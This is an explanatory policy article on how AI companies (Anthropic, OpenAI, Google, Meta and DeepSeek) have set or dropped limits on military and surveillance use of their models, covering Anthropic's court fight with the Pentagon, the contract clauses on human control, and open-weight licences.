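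Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

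By December 2026, Anthropic had won a partial victory in court. Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and ordered relief against agencies that had carried out the president's order. Those agencies may still drop Claude for lawful reasons. But the exclusion under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, and the department had stopped using it by early October.

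### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists much the same limits as Anthropic's, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

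This clause requires the department to keep a person in control only where another rule already requires it. Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to attack without a person's command, so a lawyer could conclude that the clause adds very little. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later change would not loosen it. In the wording OpenAI has published, however, only the sentence on testing gives the directive's date. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which matters because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

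The surveillance clause originally referred mostly to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI added wording on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. It added no comparable sentence on weapons.

OpenAI's technical safeguards are more substantial than its clause on weapons. The company runs the model in the cloud, controls and updates the classifiers, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working on the deployment. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, which the agreement does not provide. This argument is good in the case of a drone that has lost its link, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected or receives a target list from the cloud before launch.

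These arrangements also give OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. Anthropic could not do this, yet the department accepted OpenAI, which runs its own filters on a live service. The department apparently objected mainly to Anthropic's claim to decide which lawful uses were acceptable. The appeals court likewise concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

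### Google's change of position

In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage and later grew into today's Maven platform. Several employees resigned over the project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

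Google removed the list of products it would not develop from its AI principles in February 2025. In the revised principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The old list excluded a category of product regardless of human supervision, while the revised principles exclude none and let Google decide how much oversight is appropriate. Neither version bound customers, and Google can change its principles at any time.

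In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026), but this time management did not yield to the protest. The details are classified (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*), so the public knows the terms only through an anonymous source.

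eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the reported wording, under which the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Naming target selection is useful because OpenAI's published clause has no equivalent. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", nobody has defined "appropriate", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, 9to5Google reports, whereas OpenAI keeps control of its own.

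Google still turns down some military work. It left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Declining a project is the only condition a supplier can fully enforce, because it requires no monitoring afterwards.

### Licences for downloadable models

Developers who publish a model's weights can attach conditions only through a licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a military academy, had nevertheless built a tool for military intelligence on an earlier Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not withdraw the copy. Days later it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, which allowed Scale AI to offer its munitions chatbot. The Chinese company DeepSeek also prohibited military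 use in an early licence, then released later models under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

Standard open-source licences cannot require human control, because the usual definition of open source rules out limits on fields of use. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under one such licence, Apache 2.0, so any army can download them without accepting the limits OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon for its cloud service. If a licence does restrict military use, the developer has to discover a breach and sue to enforce the restriction, which is seldom realistic against a foreign army.

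### Should suppliers set limits?

Amodei's argument about weapons depends on Anthropic's technical knowledge. He told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such knowledge gives a supplier good reason to warn its customers and to refuse a sale for a use it considers unsafe. But the department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude themselves, and they know far more about military operations than Anthropic does. The argument would also no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. It supports the condition on surveillance less, because the main worry about AI surveillance is that it would work well.

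Another argument is that secrecy leaves suppliers as the only outsiders who can object. Anthropic was badly placed to object because it could not see how the department used Claude. Its written conditions would have relied mainly on the department's own lawyers and officers to respect them. Those staff might well have done so, and the department's determination to remove the conditions suggests that it expected them to have an effect.

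Critics reply that elected governments should set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Voters can replace a president but not a company's board, and another board might forbid something most voters want, such as defending an ally. A force with four suppliers might also have to follow four sets of rules in one operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

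These objections are strong against a supplier that intervenes in particular operations, but weaker against one that announces in advance what it will not sell. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei accepts that the department may choose another contractor, as did Judge Lin. They disagree mostly about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Congress could also settle much of the underlying question. An "any lawful use" clause protects human control only as far as the law requires it, so a statute with firm requirements would strengthen that protection and leave less for companies to decide.

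Suppliers also have limited leverage because the customer can switch to a competitor. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude. Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the department for months but did not put a person in control of any weapon.

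Minimum conditions shared by the leading developers would be harder to avoid, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company. But competition and the cost of refusing make such an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's measures, if reinstated, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even shared conditions would have little effect on small attack drones like the Molniya, which do not depend on these companies' models.
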